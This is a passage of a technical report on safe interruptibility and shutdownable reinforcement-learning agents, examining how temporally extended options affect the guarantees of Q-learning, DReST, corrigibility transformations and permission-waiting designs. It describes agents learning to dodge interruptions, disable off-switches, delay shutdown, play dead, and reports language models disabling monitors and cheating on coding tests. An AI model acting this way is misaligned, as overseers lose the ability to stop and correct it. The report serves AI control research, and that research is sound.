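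Safe interruptibility is a condition on what the agent learns under such a scheme. After many interruptions, it should act as if nobody will ever interrupt it again. Orseau and Armstrong take each point in the histories that the interrupted agent actually produces and compare the value of continuing without further interruptions under the best possible policy and under the agent's own ordinary policy. The agent is safely interruptible if, for any I and any interruption policy, there is a schedule on which θ rises to 1 and the difference in value shrinks to zero over time. In a weaker version, only the average difference over time has to shrink to zero.

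An agent that simply maximises its reward, interruptions included, can fail this test, and Orseau and Armstrong show it with two states and γ = 0.5. In state 1, action b earns 0.9 and keeps the agent there, while action a earns 1 and leads to state 2. In state 2, a earns 1 again, but an interruption forces the agent to take b, which earns nothing. Without interruptions, the best policy is always a, with a value of 1/(1 − 0.5) = 2. If θ is at least 0.5, the same policy is worth less than

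1 + 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5² × 2 = 1.75.

Staying in state 1 and always taking b has a value of 0.9/(1 − 0.5) = 1.8, so the agent does better by never entering the only state where people can interrupt it.

### Q-learning and Sarsa

Whether an agent learns to avoid interruptions depends on how it updates its estimates. Q-learning and Sarsa are two standard methods that estimate a value Q(s, a) for each action in each state. After each step, both move the estimate part of the way towards a target. If the step earned r and led to state s′, the targets are

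- Q-learning: r + γ × the highest Q(s′, a′) of any action a′;
- Sarsa: r + γQ(s′, a′), where a′ is the action the agent takes next.

Under Q-learning, the action that an interruption forces on the agent in s′ has no effect on the target. Interruptions change how often the agent tries each action, but not what it learns about the results. As long as it keeps trying every action, its estimates approach those of an agent that is never interrupted. In the example, its estimates in state 1 approach 2 for a and 1.9 for b, so it learns to prefer a. Sarsa's target includes the forced action, so a Sarsa agent learns how much it loses by being interrupted. Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible and Sarsa is not. They make Sarsa safely interruptible by drawing a′ from the agent's ordinary policy, even when an interruption forces a different action.

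Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, extend the result for Q-learning to any arrangement that replaces the agent's chosen action with another. The equations that Q-learning solves do not include the replacement, so their solution is the same with and without it. Sarsa and Q-learning respond differently to replacements because they use different actions in their learning targets. Earlier researchers had suspected that the two differ because Sarsa learns the value of the policy it is following and Q-learning does not. But one version of Sarsa that Langlois and Everitt analyse also learns about its own current policy and still ignores the replacements.

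Methods that search directly for the policy with the highest total reward have no such protection. Langlois and Everitt show that these methods can favour policies that hide from oversight or disable an off-switch. Ignoring interference has a drawback too, because an agent that doesn't account for changes to its actions won't learn to avoid damaging its own motors.

All these guarantees assume that an interruption changes which action the agent takes but not the results of each action. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) includes a test that breaks this assumption. An agent crosses a small warehouse to reach a goal worth 50 points and loses 1 point per step. The direct path passes through a cell where, half the time, an interruption holds the agent in place until the run ends, whatever it tries to do. The agent can take a longer path to press a button that disables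 the interruption, which earns the highest expected reward. Because the interruption is part of the environment, Q-learning gives the agent a reason to press the button. Leike and colleagues note that Q-learning would be safely interruptible if the interruption overrode the agent's action instead.

### Options as opaque units

Options can cause the same problem even when the interruption does override the agent's actions. The simplest way to learn the value of an option is to treat it as what Sutton and colleagues call an "indivisible, opaque unit". The learner records the state in which the option began, the total reward r, the number of steps k and the state s′ in which it ended. It then moves Q(s, o) towards

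r + γᵏ × the highest Q(s′, o′) of any option o′.

This is Q-learning with options in place of actions. A search found no published tests of safe interruptibility in agents that choose among options, so the following derivation of whether the guarantee still holds is this report's own.

Suppose an agent chooses once per run between two options. One takes ten steps and pays 1 on completion, and the other takes one step and pays 0.7. There is no discounting. At each step there is a 5% chance that an operator interrupts the agent, which ends the run with no reward. Without interruptions, the ten-step option is clearly better. With them, the agent completes it with probability 0.95¹⁰, and its estimates approach

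- ten-step option: 0.95¹⁰ × 1 ≈ 0.60;
- one-step option: 0.95 × 0.7 = 0.665.

The preference has reversed. Taking the maximum over options in the final state does not help the agent, because r already includes the damage. The interruption replaced an action at the level of steps, but at the level of options the agent chose the same option as before and got a worse result, as if the environment had changed.

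The agent's preference flips to the short option when the chance of interruption is above about 3.9% per step. For a 50-step option with the same payments, the threshold is about 0.7%. In general, if a d-step option pays R, a one-step option pays r and the chance of interruption per step is p, the agent prefers the short option when (1 − p)ᵈ⁻¹ < r/R. Grouping the same steps into longer options therefore makes the agent's preferences more sensitive to interruption.

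The agent came to prefer short options by learning to avoid interruptions. This preference is not harmful in itself, and an operator might even welcome the extra decision points, but if one of the agent's options passed the stop button and disabled it, the same updates would raise that option's value. The switch to short options also depends on the agent permanently losing something when it is interrupted. If it could start again after each interruption without losing anything, the ten-step option would be worth 1 again.

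*Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2017) defines a "neutral" learning rule, which helps locate the fault. A rule is neutral if its update does not depend on θ and if, given the state, the action and the current estimates, the experience the agent learns from does not depend on θ either. Q-learning over single steps is neutral, but the opaque version is not, because an option's total reward and final state depend on how often people interrupt it. The paper studies groups of agents, where one agent can learn from another's interruptions. For example, Bob's self-driving car learns to follow Adam's too closely, because Adam then becomes afraid to brake and stops interrupting his car.

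### Updating inside the option

Sutton and colleagues also describe a method that learns from every step of an option. After each step, it updates every option whose policy would have chosen the action the agent took. If the step earned r and led to s′, and β is the probability that the option ends there, the target for option o is

r + γ[(1 − β)Q(s′, o) + β × the highest Q(s′, o′)].

The target takes the value of continuing if the option continues and the value of the best new choice if it ends.

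In the ten-step example, the agent first learns that the last step gives a reward of 1, then that the step before it leads to a position worth 1, and so on back to the start. If an operator interrupts the agent at the fourth step, it takes the action "halt", which the option's policy would never have chosen, so the method doesn't update its estimate for the option. The estimates approach 1 for the ten-step option and 0.7 for the alternative, so the agent still prefers the ten-step option.

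Sutton and colleagues prove that these estimates converge whichever options the agent runs while learning, provided that it tries every action in every state infinitely often. The method therefore tolerates interruptions, but θ has to stay below 1 during training, because an agent that an operator always stopped at the fourth step would never learn the reward for the tenth. The proof covers only Markov options with deterministic policies. Wan and colleagues later developed a version for average reward that also handles options with stochastic policies. They point out that switching works only with methods that learn inside options, because methods that treat options as opaque need each one to run to completion.

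How the designer represents the request also matters. If the request is part of the state and every option ends when it appears, the agent's behaviour is easy to judge. But the target then includes a 5% chance at each step of entering a state where the agent can only halt, so the estimates fall back to 0.60 and 0.665. To get both a prompt stop and unbiased learning, the designer has to let the request end the option during execution but leave it out when calculating the target. This follows Orseau and Armstrong's advice to treat the interruption as part of the agent and not of its task.

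Options with memory are harder to protect. According to Sutton and colleagues, an agent may have to finish a semi-Markov option before evaluating it. Options with time limits, which are otherwise useful for limiting the wait, also have this problem. Adding a step counter to the state solves it for time limits, but more complicated memory may need more.

Another approach is to let the agent finish the interrupted option in a simulation and learn from the simulated result. *Enter the Matrix* (Riedl and Harrison, 2017) proposes this for interruptions in general. In one of its test worlds, an agent earns 10 points for each step in a work area and loses 1 for each step elsewhere. A simulated person occasionally touches a red button, and remote control then steers the agent away from the work area. The agent can also go to the button and disable it. Riedl and Harrison report that the basic idea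 worked in preliminary tests in simple worlds like this one. In the ten-step example, a perfect simulation would complete every interrupted option and restore the option's value of 1, but an inaccurate simulation would introduce new errors.

### Discarding interrupted runs

Deleting every interrupted run from the training data may seem simpler, and it would work in the ten-step example because interruptions occur at random there. The remaining runs give a reward of 1 or 0.7, so both estimates are correct.

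But operators rarely interrupt at random. Suppose instead that the ten-step option goes wrong at the fifth step in half of all runs and then yields no reward, and that the operator stops exactly those runs. The option's true value is 0.5, less than the one-step option's 0.7. After the deletions, only the successful runs are left, so the agent estimates the ten-step option's value at 1 and prefers it, even though the operator has to stop it half the time.

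The forum post *Removing interrupted histories doesn't debias*, which Orseau and Armstrong cite, gives an example in a standard decision process. The agent chooses between action *b*, worth γ/2, and action *a*, worth γ/3. Action *a* can lead to a state in which an interruption always occurs. Deleting the interrupted runs makes the better outcome of *a* look certain and raises its estimate to 2γ/3, so the agent switches to *a* and is interrupted more often. The bias persists if interruptions in that state are very likely but not certain.

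Test results can go wrong in the same way. Leike and colleagues score agents in their off-switch test only on uninterrupted runs. They warn that this measure can fail if the agent knows in advance whether it will be interrupted, and that training on it can introduce a bias.

Deleting less data avoids the problem. El Mhamdi and colleagues prove that agents learning independently in a group can be made safe by removing individual interrupted observations, if the agents can detect interruptions. Learning inside the option has a similar effect for a single agent with options. The agent keeps the steps before the interruption, including the fifth step, where the option went wrong, and leaves out only the halt. It also needs a few uninterrupted runs to learn that an option that has gone wrong yields no reward. Its estimate then approaches the correct value of 0.5.

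### Stops that the agent can foresee

An agent that acts as if nobody will interrupt it again also does not prepare for interruptions. Orseau and Armstrong raise this problem for scheduled stops, such as an hour-long shutdown at 2 a.m. every night. The agent should not resist such a stop, but it should arrange its work so that the stop does little harm. They suggest this may need a completely different solution.

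Options let the designer handle part of the problem outside the learning process. If the switch-over takes three minutes, its initiation set can exclude the last three minutes before 2 a.m., so the agent never takes the shop offline just before it has to stop. The agent doesn't need to learn that interruptions are harmful, and its estimates don't change. A general instruction to plan around scheduled stops would be riskier, because the agent that deleted the old table before its 5 p.m. review was also planning around the schedule.

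## Do designs for shutdownable agents depend on how time is divided?

Safe interruptibility concerns what an agent learns. Other designs for shutdownable agents change what the agent prefers or make it wait for permission. These designs also rely on a unit of time, usually a single step in a simple model, so their guarantees may mean something different for an agent whose actions are options lasting minutes or hours.

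### Preferences only between runs of the same length

Thorstad sets out the assumptions behind a theorem by Thornley about why agents might resist shutdown. The theorem assumes, among other things, that the agent has consistent preferences, plans by working backwards from later choices, and doesn't care about the shutdown button for its own sake. Such an agent compares the lotteries (possible outcomes with their probabilities) that would follow if it tampered with the button or left it alone. If it expects to achieve more by running longer, it will tend to tamper.

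Thornley's remedy is to train agents that have no preference about when they are shut down. Such an agent may prefer one trajectory to another only if both have the same length, meaning that shutdown comes after the same number of timesteps. Preference is defined here by behaviour, so an agent prefers A to B if it always chooses A, and has no preference if it chooses between them at random.

Thornley argues that an agent with no preference among trajectory lengths would not choose at random whether to resist shutdown, because a competent agent never treats any shutdown time as impossible, whatever it does. Resisting and allowing shutdown are then two lotteries over the same lengths with different probabilities, and the agent can prefer one lottery to the other. Thornley compares the agent to a customer who wins a free ice cream, with the flavour decided by a spinning wheel. If the customer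 has no preference among the flavours, they won't pay a dollar to bias the wheel. Similarly, an agent with no preference among lengths won't give anything up to make one of them more likely.

Thornley calls this condition Neutrality. The agent compares two lotteries one length at a time. If A is at least as good as B at every possible length and better at one or more, the agent chooses A, however likely each length is. In Thornley's example, an agent that wants paperclips can give up one paperclip to make a later shutdown more likely:

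| Choice | Shutdown after 1 timestep | Shutdown after 2 timesteps | Expected paperclips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow shutdown | 1 paperclip (90% likely) | 3 paperclips (10% likely) | 1.2 |
| Resist | 0 paperclips (10% likely) | 2 paperclips (90% likely) | 1.8 |

An agent that maximises expected paperclips resists shutdown, but a neutral agent allows it, because it gets one more paperclip at either length by doing so. Thornley expects most real cases to be similar, since resisting takes time, energy or computing power that the agent could have used to pursue its goal.

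Neutral agents can be reckless. In another of Thornley's examples, an agent that raises money for its user steals $2 instead of earning $1, although the theft makes early shutdown 99% likely and will probably cost the user another $100. Thornley accepts this recklessness because people can then shut the agent down and retrain it. In *Corrigibility Transformation*, Hudson (2026) objects that these agents treat even a tiny chance of surviving a shutdown command as if it were guaranteed. Hudson argues that this can hurt their performance and falls short of corrigibility.

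### Training agents to be neutral

Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, proposed a reward function for training such agents, called DReST (Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories). The agent plays the same environment many times in a row. In run number i, a coin of value c earns

λ^(n − (i − 1)/k) × c/m

where λ is a constant between 0 and 1, n is the number of earlier runs with the same length as this one, k is the number of possible lengths, and m is the most the agent could collect in a run of this length. Dividing by m removes the advantage of longer runs, and the power of λ discourages repetition. With two possible lengths and λ = 0.8, an agent that has chosen three long runs and one short one has its next reward multiplied by 0.8 for a long run and 1.25 for a short one.

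In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) used DReST with two standard algorithms, PPO and A2C, to train neural-network agents in small grids, then tested them on new grids. Shutdown comes after a fixed number of timesteps unless the agent steps on a button that delays it. A forum post with the same title adds results for two language models, which chose between written descriptions of short and long runs.

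The table compares DReST agents with agents trained on an ordinary reward and, for the language models, with the same model before training. Neutrality is 0 if the agent always chooses the same length and 1 if it chooses each length equally often. Usefulness is the share of the available reward that the agent collects, given the length it chose.

| Agent | Neutrality without DReST | Neutrality with DReST | Usefulness without DReST | Usefulness with DReST |
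|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.00 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.74 |
| A2C | 0.00 | 0.77 | 0.64 | 0.74 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.01 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 1.00 |

The higher usefulness in the grids surprised Cullen and colleagues, who suspect that random choices keep the agents from fitting the training grids too closely.

A harder test measures whether the language models will give up points to make a later shutdown more likely, which they never had the chance to do in training. In one prompt, the model is drafting a speech. It has a 60% chance of being shut down after 60,000 timesteps, for a score of 4. Otherwise it will be shut down after 110,000 timesteps, for a score of 9. The model can lower the chance of the earlier shutdown to 30%, but this reduces its score by one point whenever shutdown comes. Giving up the point raises the expected score from 6 to 6.5, but a neutral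 model would refuse to do so.

Training reduced the average probability of paying from 62% to 30% for Qwen and from 42% to 23% for Llama. The share of prompts on which paying was the most likely choice fell much further, from 59% to 1% and from 53% to 0%. The averages are more relevant to a model that picks its answers at random according to their probabilities, which would still pay in a quarter to a third of cases. Llama also became reluctant to delay shutdown even when this would have improved its score at every length, so it seems to have learned a broader aversion than Neutrality requires. In an earlier experiment by Cullen and colleagues, a smaller model that could keep running longer by influencing its human overseer did so in 91% of cases after ordinary training and 47% after DReST.

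In these prompts, a single choice covers tens of thousands of timesteps, and the prompt states how many. The results therefore show how models respond to stated lengths, but not what a model would treat as equal lengths during its own work.

### Counting options instead of steps

The following test of the proposal is original to this report. Suppose an agent acts through options, and its designer counts each option as one timestep. Every run contains three options, all lasting ten steps or all lasting fifteen, so shutdown comes after 30 or 45 steps. The agent can give up one point to make the longer run more likely.

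| Choice | Shutdown after 30 steps | Shutdown after 45 steps | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow the earlier shutdown | Score 6 (90% likely) | Score 9 (10% likely) | 6.3 |
| Pay for a delay | Score 5 (10% likely) | Score 8 (90% likely) | 7.7 |

The runs have different lengths when length is counted in steps. Paying to delay shutdown lowers the score by a point at either length, so a neutral agent allows the earlier shutdown. If length is counted in options instead, every run has length three, so the agent prefers the higher expected score. Neutrality then requires the agent to pay for the delay and no longer protects the operator.

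Training would make this worse. If run length is counted in steps, the best 30-step run earns 6/6 and the best 45-step run earns 9/9, before any discount for repetition. If it is counted in options, m is 9 for both, so the shorter run earns 6/9 and the longer one 9/9. The agent would learn to prefer later shutdowns, which DReST is meant to prevent.

Measuring length in options can also give different lengths to runs that end at the same moment. If one agent finishes a job in three options and another ruins it in six, and both are shut down after 30 steps, the runs have lengths three and six. An agent trained with this measure should choose between them at random.

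Thornley's best reply would be that the designer can measure length with a clock. Thornley suggests defining shutdown as the receipt of a specific signal, and an operator can record when that signal arrives regardless of how the agent divides up its work. This answers the objection, but it makes the choice of clock part of the design. Counting commands would not be enough, because some commands, such as copying the rows in the database migration, take far longer than others.

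The clock's unit also matters. With a unit of one hour, the agent could use resources to delay shutdown by almost an hour without changing the measured length of its run. With a unit of one millisecond, it would hardly ever repeat a length, so DReST would do little to discourage it from always choosing a late shutdown. A sensible unit is the longest delay the operator could accept.

Even with a clock, another problem arises when agents commit themselves in advance. In Thornley's example, an agent is about to learn how much it could earn by running for longer. If the news is bad, it will run for three timesteps and earn $2 in total. If the news is good, it will probably be shut down after two timesteps, again with $2, but a third timestep would bring the total to $5. Before the news arrives, the agent can build a robot that will resist shutdown on its behalf if the news is good. Average earnings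 in three-timestep runs then rise from $2.50 to $3.33, because a larger share of those runs follow good news, while two-timestep runs still earn $2. A neutral agent therefore builds the robot if it costs nothing.

Thornley doesn't expect this to matter much in practice. Once the agent has heard the news, it won't pay to resist, so it has to bind itself beforehand, which is usually expensive. In the example, a robot that costs $1 is no longer worth building. But an agent that runs every option to its end binds itself whenever it starts one. If an option includes the rule "delay the shutdown if the news is good", choosing it works like building the robot but requires nothing beyond the resistance itself. This problem is again this report's own inference, and it disappears if the agent reconsiders at every step, because the agent will drop the plan when the news arrives.

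### Stopping at once and stopping eventually

Definitions of good shutdown behaviour also differ in how soon the agent has to stop. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, model a single stop request with one decision by the agent before it and another after it. Their example is a chatbot trained to keep people talking. Before the request, it could manipulate the user into staying, and after the request it could open a new chat window. They call an agent "shutdown instructable" if it meets three conditions:

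- obedience: it always shuts down when the person requests it;
- vigilance: it ensures that the person requests shutdown whenever stopping would be better for them, on average, than letting it continue;
- caution: shutting it down would not, on average, leave the person below a neutral level of welfare.

Carey and Everitt prove that an agent that meets all three conditions does the person no harm on average. The caution condition is meant to prevent an agent from making itself so indispensable that nobody dares to switch it off.

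For longer tasks, they suggest defining a separate shutdown problem at each time step, where the current decision comes after the request and all earlier decisions come before it. Whether an agent counts as obedient then depends on what counts as a step. As with the earlier rule about halting, an agent that treats the whole database migration as one option can finish it after a stop request and still count as obedient.

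The caution condition limits this problem. The agent has deleted the old table by the time it halts, and if this leaves the owner badly enough off on average, the agent fails the condition even when its designer measures time in options. But an agent whose delay is merely unwelcome would still pass.

Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna (2024), in *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents*, use a weaker standard. They mark certain states as safe, such as being shut down, and assume an agent can't leave a safe state. For agents that come close to maximising their reward, they measure safety by the expected number of steps until the agent reaches one. They acknowledge an agent can resist for a while, or improperly influence the decision to shut it down, and still count as safe if it shuts down later.

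They ask whether a safe agent stays safe when its environment changes slightly. Suppose every policy within ε of the best possible value reaches a safe state in fewer than N expected steps. They prove that in a sufficiently similar environment, every policy within ε/2 of the best does so in fewer than N + 1 expected steps, unless it "plays dead". An agent plays dead by entering a state that closely resembles shutdown but that it can leave.

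An allowance of one extra step is usually trivial if a step is one command, but it could mean two hours of copying if a step is an option. If no option lasts more than d commands on average, N expected options take at most N × d expected commands. Without such a limit, the theorem doesn't limit how long the operator has to wait.

If every option ends, whether an agent eventually shuts down doesn't depend on whether time is divided into steps or options. The two levels agree only because the standard is so weak that an agent can ignore a stop request for a week before shutting down and still meet it.

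One compromise is to set a deadline. Gunter and colleagues note that a designer could count a state as safe only if the agent has shut down within five minutes of deployment. For stop requests, it would make more sense to measure the deadline from when the request arrives. The verdict would then be the same whether the agent's behaviour is divided into steps or options.

### Accepting updates one action at a time

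Hudson proposes a way to turn almost any goal into one that accepts updates, including shutdown. The method has three parts:

1. For every action, the agent can choose to accept or refuse any update that arrives. Refusing is free, so an agent that wants to avoid updates has no reason to spend effort on blocking them.
2. The agent predicts how well each action would serve its original goal if it refused updates. Its new reward for choosing the action is this prediction, whether it actually accepts or refuses.
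3. The agent receives a small bonus δ for accepting.

The new goal is short-sighted, because the agent cares only about the reward for its present choice and receives that reward before it acts. It can still plan well, since the predictions cover the long run. Hudson illustrates the method with a grid like Leike and colleagues' off-switch test, where the agent can go directly to its goal or first press a button that blocks shutdown requests. With invented values, the choices compare as follows:

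| Choice | Value under the original goal | Reward under the new goal |
|---|---|---|
| Go directly and refuse updates | 10 | 10 |
| Go directly and accept updates | 6 | 10 + δ |
| Press the button and refuse updates | 8 | 8 |
| Press the button and accept updates | 8 | 8 + δ |

Under the new goal, the best choice is to go directly and accept updates.

Hudson tested this in a grid with authorised and unauthorised interruptions and a button to block each kind. The agent should block only the unauthorised kind. It usually did so with the transformed goal, but almost never with ordinary training, extra rewards for updates or a hard-coded rule to accept them. In a second grid, agents picked fruit and sometimes received an update to their goal. The transformed goal again came closest to the intended behaviour, although a large reward for updates did about as well.

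Hudson also tried the method on three language models by describing the transformed goal in the prompt. The models had to pass coding tests that they could pass only by cheating, and a monitor would shut them down if it detected them planning to cheat. When they could disable the monitor, they did so in 73% of cases with the original goal and 1% with the transformed one. They still cheated in about 90% of cases.

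Hudson's distinction between corrigible and interruptible goals matters for long options. An agent with a corrigible goal makes the same choices whether or not it expects its goal to be updated. If the goal is interruptible, the agent's choices also don't depend on whether it expects someone to cut an action short. Hudson notes that an agent that cares about the results of its actions can still be corrigible if updates take effect only after the current action ends. Waiting hardly matters if the action is a single command, but for a long option it brings back the delays of call-and-return execution.

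Transformed goals are interruptible as well as corrigible. This also helps with the agent that learned to prefer a one-step option because operators kept interrupting its ten-step one. The agent now predicts rewards as if it will refuse interruptions, so it expects 1 + δ from the ten-step option and 0.7 + δ from the one-step option. It chooses the ten-step option and still accepts a stop request partway through.

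The transformation does less to control the steps inside an option, and this report identifies two resulting problems. First, if every copying option the agent has learned begins by blocking stop requests, the agent can choose to "accept updates" and still never receive one. Second, adding an option without this step may not help. Hudson points out that the method doesn't rule out blocking updates when doing so doesn't reduce the agent's reward. The extra step slightly reduces the reward if the designer discounts at every step, but not if the designer discounts only once per option. In that case, the agent has no reason to prefer the option without it. The designer should therefore discount for time spent inside options and also train the options' own policies not to block requests.

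### Waiting for permission

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, gives the agent five separate objectives in order of priority:

1. Wait for the human's decision.
2. Keep the off-switch working.
3. Tell the truth.
4. Avoid actions that change what is possible later.
5. Do the task.

Nayebi proves that no single reward function can satisfy all five of Soares and colleagues' desiderata throughout a class of environments where the agent can tamper with its rewards and some catastrophes earn reward. Nayebi's design instead uses separate objectives, weighted so that success at the task can't compensate for a safety failure.

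The basic result is for a one-round game. The agent can act immediately (which disables the off-switch), shut itself down, or wait for a person to either allow the action or switch the agent off. On the top objective, waiting scores +1 and the other two options score −1, so the best policy is always to wait. Nayebi extends the guarantee to tasks with many steps, with a limit on the probability of a safety violation when the agent has learned the objectives imperfectly.

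How much control the owner gets when an agent waits for permission depends on what counts as an action. In the database migration, the owner makes twelve decisions if the agent asks before each command, three if it asks before each option, and one if the whole job is a single action. The agent waits every time it should in all three cases, but in the last it runs all twelve commands on a single permission, including command 11, which deletes the old table. Asking before every command takes more of the owner's time, so it might be reasonable for the agent to ask before each option and again before command 11.

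When actions are long, Nayebi's second objective can miss a temporary loss of the off-switch. It penalises the agent for any difference between the switch's expected reliability before an action and after it. Suppose an option updates the agent's control software, which turns the switch off at the second step and back on at the last. The agent receives a penalty at both steps if each step is judged separately, but none if the option is judged as one action, because the switch works before the option starts and after it ends. A designer could close this gap by basing the penalty on the switch's lowest reliability at any moment during the option. The fourth objective also compares before and after, so it can miss a temporary outage of the shop in the same way. The third objective doesn't require the agent to warn anyone, because staying silent doesn't count as lying.

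## Do learned options mark real units of behaviour?

In the examples so far, a designer or an observer drew the boundaries between options, and drawing them elsewhere could change the verdict. Some agents learn their own options during training, so a judge could use those instead of drawing new boundaries. This works only if the learned boundaries reflect something about the task or the agent's behaviour, such as the end of a subtask, and don't move whenever the developer changes a training setting.

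### Learning where options end

Most early methods looked for useful subgoals and then trained options to reach them. *The Option-Critic Architecture* (Bacon, Harb and Precup, 2016) lets the agent learn its options directly from the task's reward. The designer specifies only the number of options, and any option can start in any state. The agent learns a policy and a termination condition for each option, as well as a policy for choosing among them.

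The "critic" is the part of the agent that estimates values. It compares Q(s, o), the value of carrying on with option o in state s, with V(s), the value of choosing again there. The difference is the option's advantage:

A(s, o) = Q(s, o) − V(s)

After each step, the method slightly changes the probability that the current option ends in the state the agent has just reached. The probability rises if the advantage is negative and falls if it is positive. For example, if carrying on is worth 5 and choosing again is worth 6, the advantage is −1 and the option becomes more likely to end there. This update resembles the switching rule, but it changes the option itself.

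The first results were encouraging. In the four-room grid, agents with four or eight options learned to end them mostly near the doorways, where Sutton and colleagues had ended their hand-made options. The agents learned this although nobody had specified doorways as useful. In the Atari game Seaquest, an agent with two options used one to move up and the other to move down.

### Why learned options shrink

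Bacon and colleagues also saw that options tended to shorten during training. They expected this, because single steps are enough to solve any Markov decision process and the agent gains no reward from committing for longer. *When Waiting is not an Option* (Harb, Bacon and colleagues, 2017) reports that the probability of ending an option in Atari games quickly rose to 100%, so every option lasted a single step.

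If V(s) is the value of the best available option, that option has an advantage of zero and every worse option has a negative one, so training can raise the probability of ending an option but never lower it. Harutyunyan, Dabney and colleagues (2019), in *The Termination Critic*, add that another option may look better only because the value estimates are noisy. In an example of this report's own, if two options are equally good and the errors in their estimates are independent, the current option will look worse about half the time, and each time it does, training will raise its probability of ending.

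A judge who took the units from such an agent would end up back at the level of single steps.

### Paying for switches and predicting endings

Bacon and colleagues countered the shrinking by adding 0.01 to every advantage A. Harb and colleagues then justified this kind of addition with a "deliberation cost" η, a penalty for each switch that reflects the computation needed to choose an option. Training then uses A + η in place of A, so an option becomes more likely to end only where another choice looks better by more than η.

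In Amidar, an Atari game played on a grid of paths, agents trained with this cost kept the same option for long stretches and ended it at certain intersections. These boundaries depend on the size of the cost, η, even though they look meaningful. Harb and colleagues tested costs of 0.01 and 0.02. Suppose an option's advantage in some state averages −0.015 during training. Adding the lower cost gives −0.005, which makes the option more likely to end there, but adding the higher cost gives 0.005, which makes it less likely to.

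They also point out that games with many high rewards need a larger cost. So if a designer multiplied every reward by ten and kept the same cost, the highest-scoring behaviour would stay the same, but the options could end in different places.

Choosing the switching penalty with the highest score doesn't settle the question either. When agents counted only the immediate penalty for switching, a penalty of 0.02 scored best in all four games. When they also counted the penalties for later switches, the best value ranged from 0.015 to 0.03, depending on the game.

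Harutyunyan and colleagues found the method highly sensitive to the cost. In their version of the four-room task, the options it produced tended to end either everywhere or nowhere. Their alternative, the termination critic, ignores reward when it learns where options should end. It tries to make each option's final state predictable by minimising the entropy

H(X | o)

where X is the state in which option o ends. Entropy measures how spread out the possibilities are. It is zero if the option always ends in the same state, and one bit if it ends in either of two states equally often. The resulting options ended in small, distinct regions, and the agents learned faster than those trained with a deliberation cost.

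However, the entropy is zero whenever an option always ends in the same state, whichever state that is, so the objective doesn't favour the end of a subtask over any other state. Harutyunyan and colleagues say that which state the option settles on depends on how learning unfolds. In a small test, the option came to end in the most visited state, unless the initial probability of ending there was too low. An option also doesn't have to end in a sensible place to be useful. The same paper's planning tests confirmed earlier reports that even options with random policies and random endings help a planner that otherwise has only single-step actions.

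### Forcing every option to end after one step

Liu and Jing (2026), in *When Do Options Help?*, tested whether the option endings that option-critic learns help the agent. They compared ordinary option-critic agents with agents whose options always ended after one step. In the second group, an option is only a label for one of several policies, and the agent picks a label again at every step.

The agents had to find a doorway in a four-room grid with 104 open cells. In the main comparison, each step carried a penalty of 1, so the best policy was to take the shortest path. Liu and Jing trained agents with one, two, four and eight options in five versions of the grid, which differed in how often the agent was moved somewhere else at random. They repeated the training with 350 random seeds, the numbers that determine all the chance events in a training run. They then froze each agent and calculated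 exactly how many steps it would need on average, counting at most 1,000.

| Number of options | Expected steps, learned endings | Expected steps, forced endings | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 962.5 | 963.2 | −0.7 (−2.6 to 1.2) |
| 2 | 821.4 | 822.3 | −0.9 (−7.9 to 6.2) |
| 4 | 377.2 | 384.4 | −7.2 (−21.3 to 7.0) |
| 8 | 117.4 | 122.5 | −5.1 (−12.8 to 2.6) |

Adding options made the agents about eight times faster, whether or not the options had any duration. All four intervals include zero, but a benefit from learned endings is still possible, especially with four options. It would be tiny compared with the effect of adding options.

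Learned endings did affect performance in another comparison, where the agent earned a reward only at the goal. Liu and Jing counted the agent's steps during the last 100 training runs. With two options, agents with learned endings took 12–24% fewer steps than agents with forced endings, but with eight options they took 11–37% more. If the endings marked useful subtasks, they would be unlikely to become harmful as the number of options grew.

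Liu and Jing explain this with a proof. Training pushes the agent to continue an option only if it is worth more than choosing again. When the agent uses the same estimates to choose its next option, the value of choosing again, V(s), equals the highest option value, Q(s, o). No option can then be worth more than choosing again, so the learned rule ends every option after one step, exactly as the forced rule does.

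The two rules differ when the agent tries to explore an option with a low estimate, because the learned rule can block the attempt. In one of Liu and Jing's examples, a good option gives a reward of 1 three times out of four and a bad option always gives 0.5. There is a one in sixteen chance that the agent's first two tries of the good option both give no reward. Its estimate for that option then falls to 0, and the learned rule keeps it on the bad option permanently. The interruption theorem doesn't rule this out, because it assumes correct values. In another example, the same blocking keeps the agent from wasting time on a worse option.

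These results mean that an agent's log may not show how many decision points the agent had. If the log shows option 3 running for forty steps, the agent may have chosen it once and been unable to reconsider, or chosen it forty times in a row. Its movements may be identical in both cases, so a judge would have to inspect the termination rule or interrupt the agent to tell them apart.

### Backup for options that have stopped learning

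Having more options may help for a reason other than their duration. Liu and Jing trace the improvement to a fault in how each option learns its policy. Option-critic's original settings multiply every advantage by 250 before it affects the choice of action. Suppose an option starts with four equally likely actions in some cell. If the first action it tries has an advantage of only 0.032, that action's probability jumps from 25% to over 99.9%. The option then almost never tries the others, so it is unlikely to discover if one of them is better. Liu and Jing call this "policy necrosis".

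An option counted as necrotic in a cell if its preferred action there didn't bring the agent closer to the goal. In a version of the grid where half of all moves sent the agent to a random cell, the average option was necrotic in about 59% of cells, however many options the agent had. But the share of cells where every option was necrotic fell from 59% with one option to 36.5% with two, 15.5% with four and 3.9% with eight. Additional options therefore work as backups, because they fail in partly different cells. If eight options failed independently, all of them would be necrotic in only about 1.5% of cells.

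To check this explanation, Liu and Jing repaired the fault in the version with a reward only at the goal. Halfway through training, they made some agents choose a random action 10% of the time, then switched this off for the final evaluation. Once their options could learn properly, the agents no longer needed extra options as backup. Repaired agents with a single option took 55.4 steps on average, compared with 306.7 for unrepaired agents, and improved with all 350 seeds. With eight options, repaired agents did slightly worse than unrepaired ones, taking 60.4 steps against 56.4.

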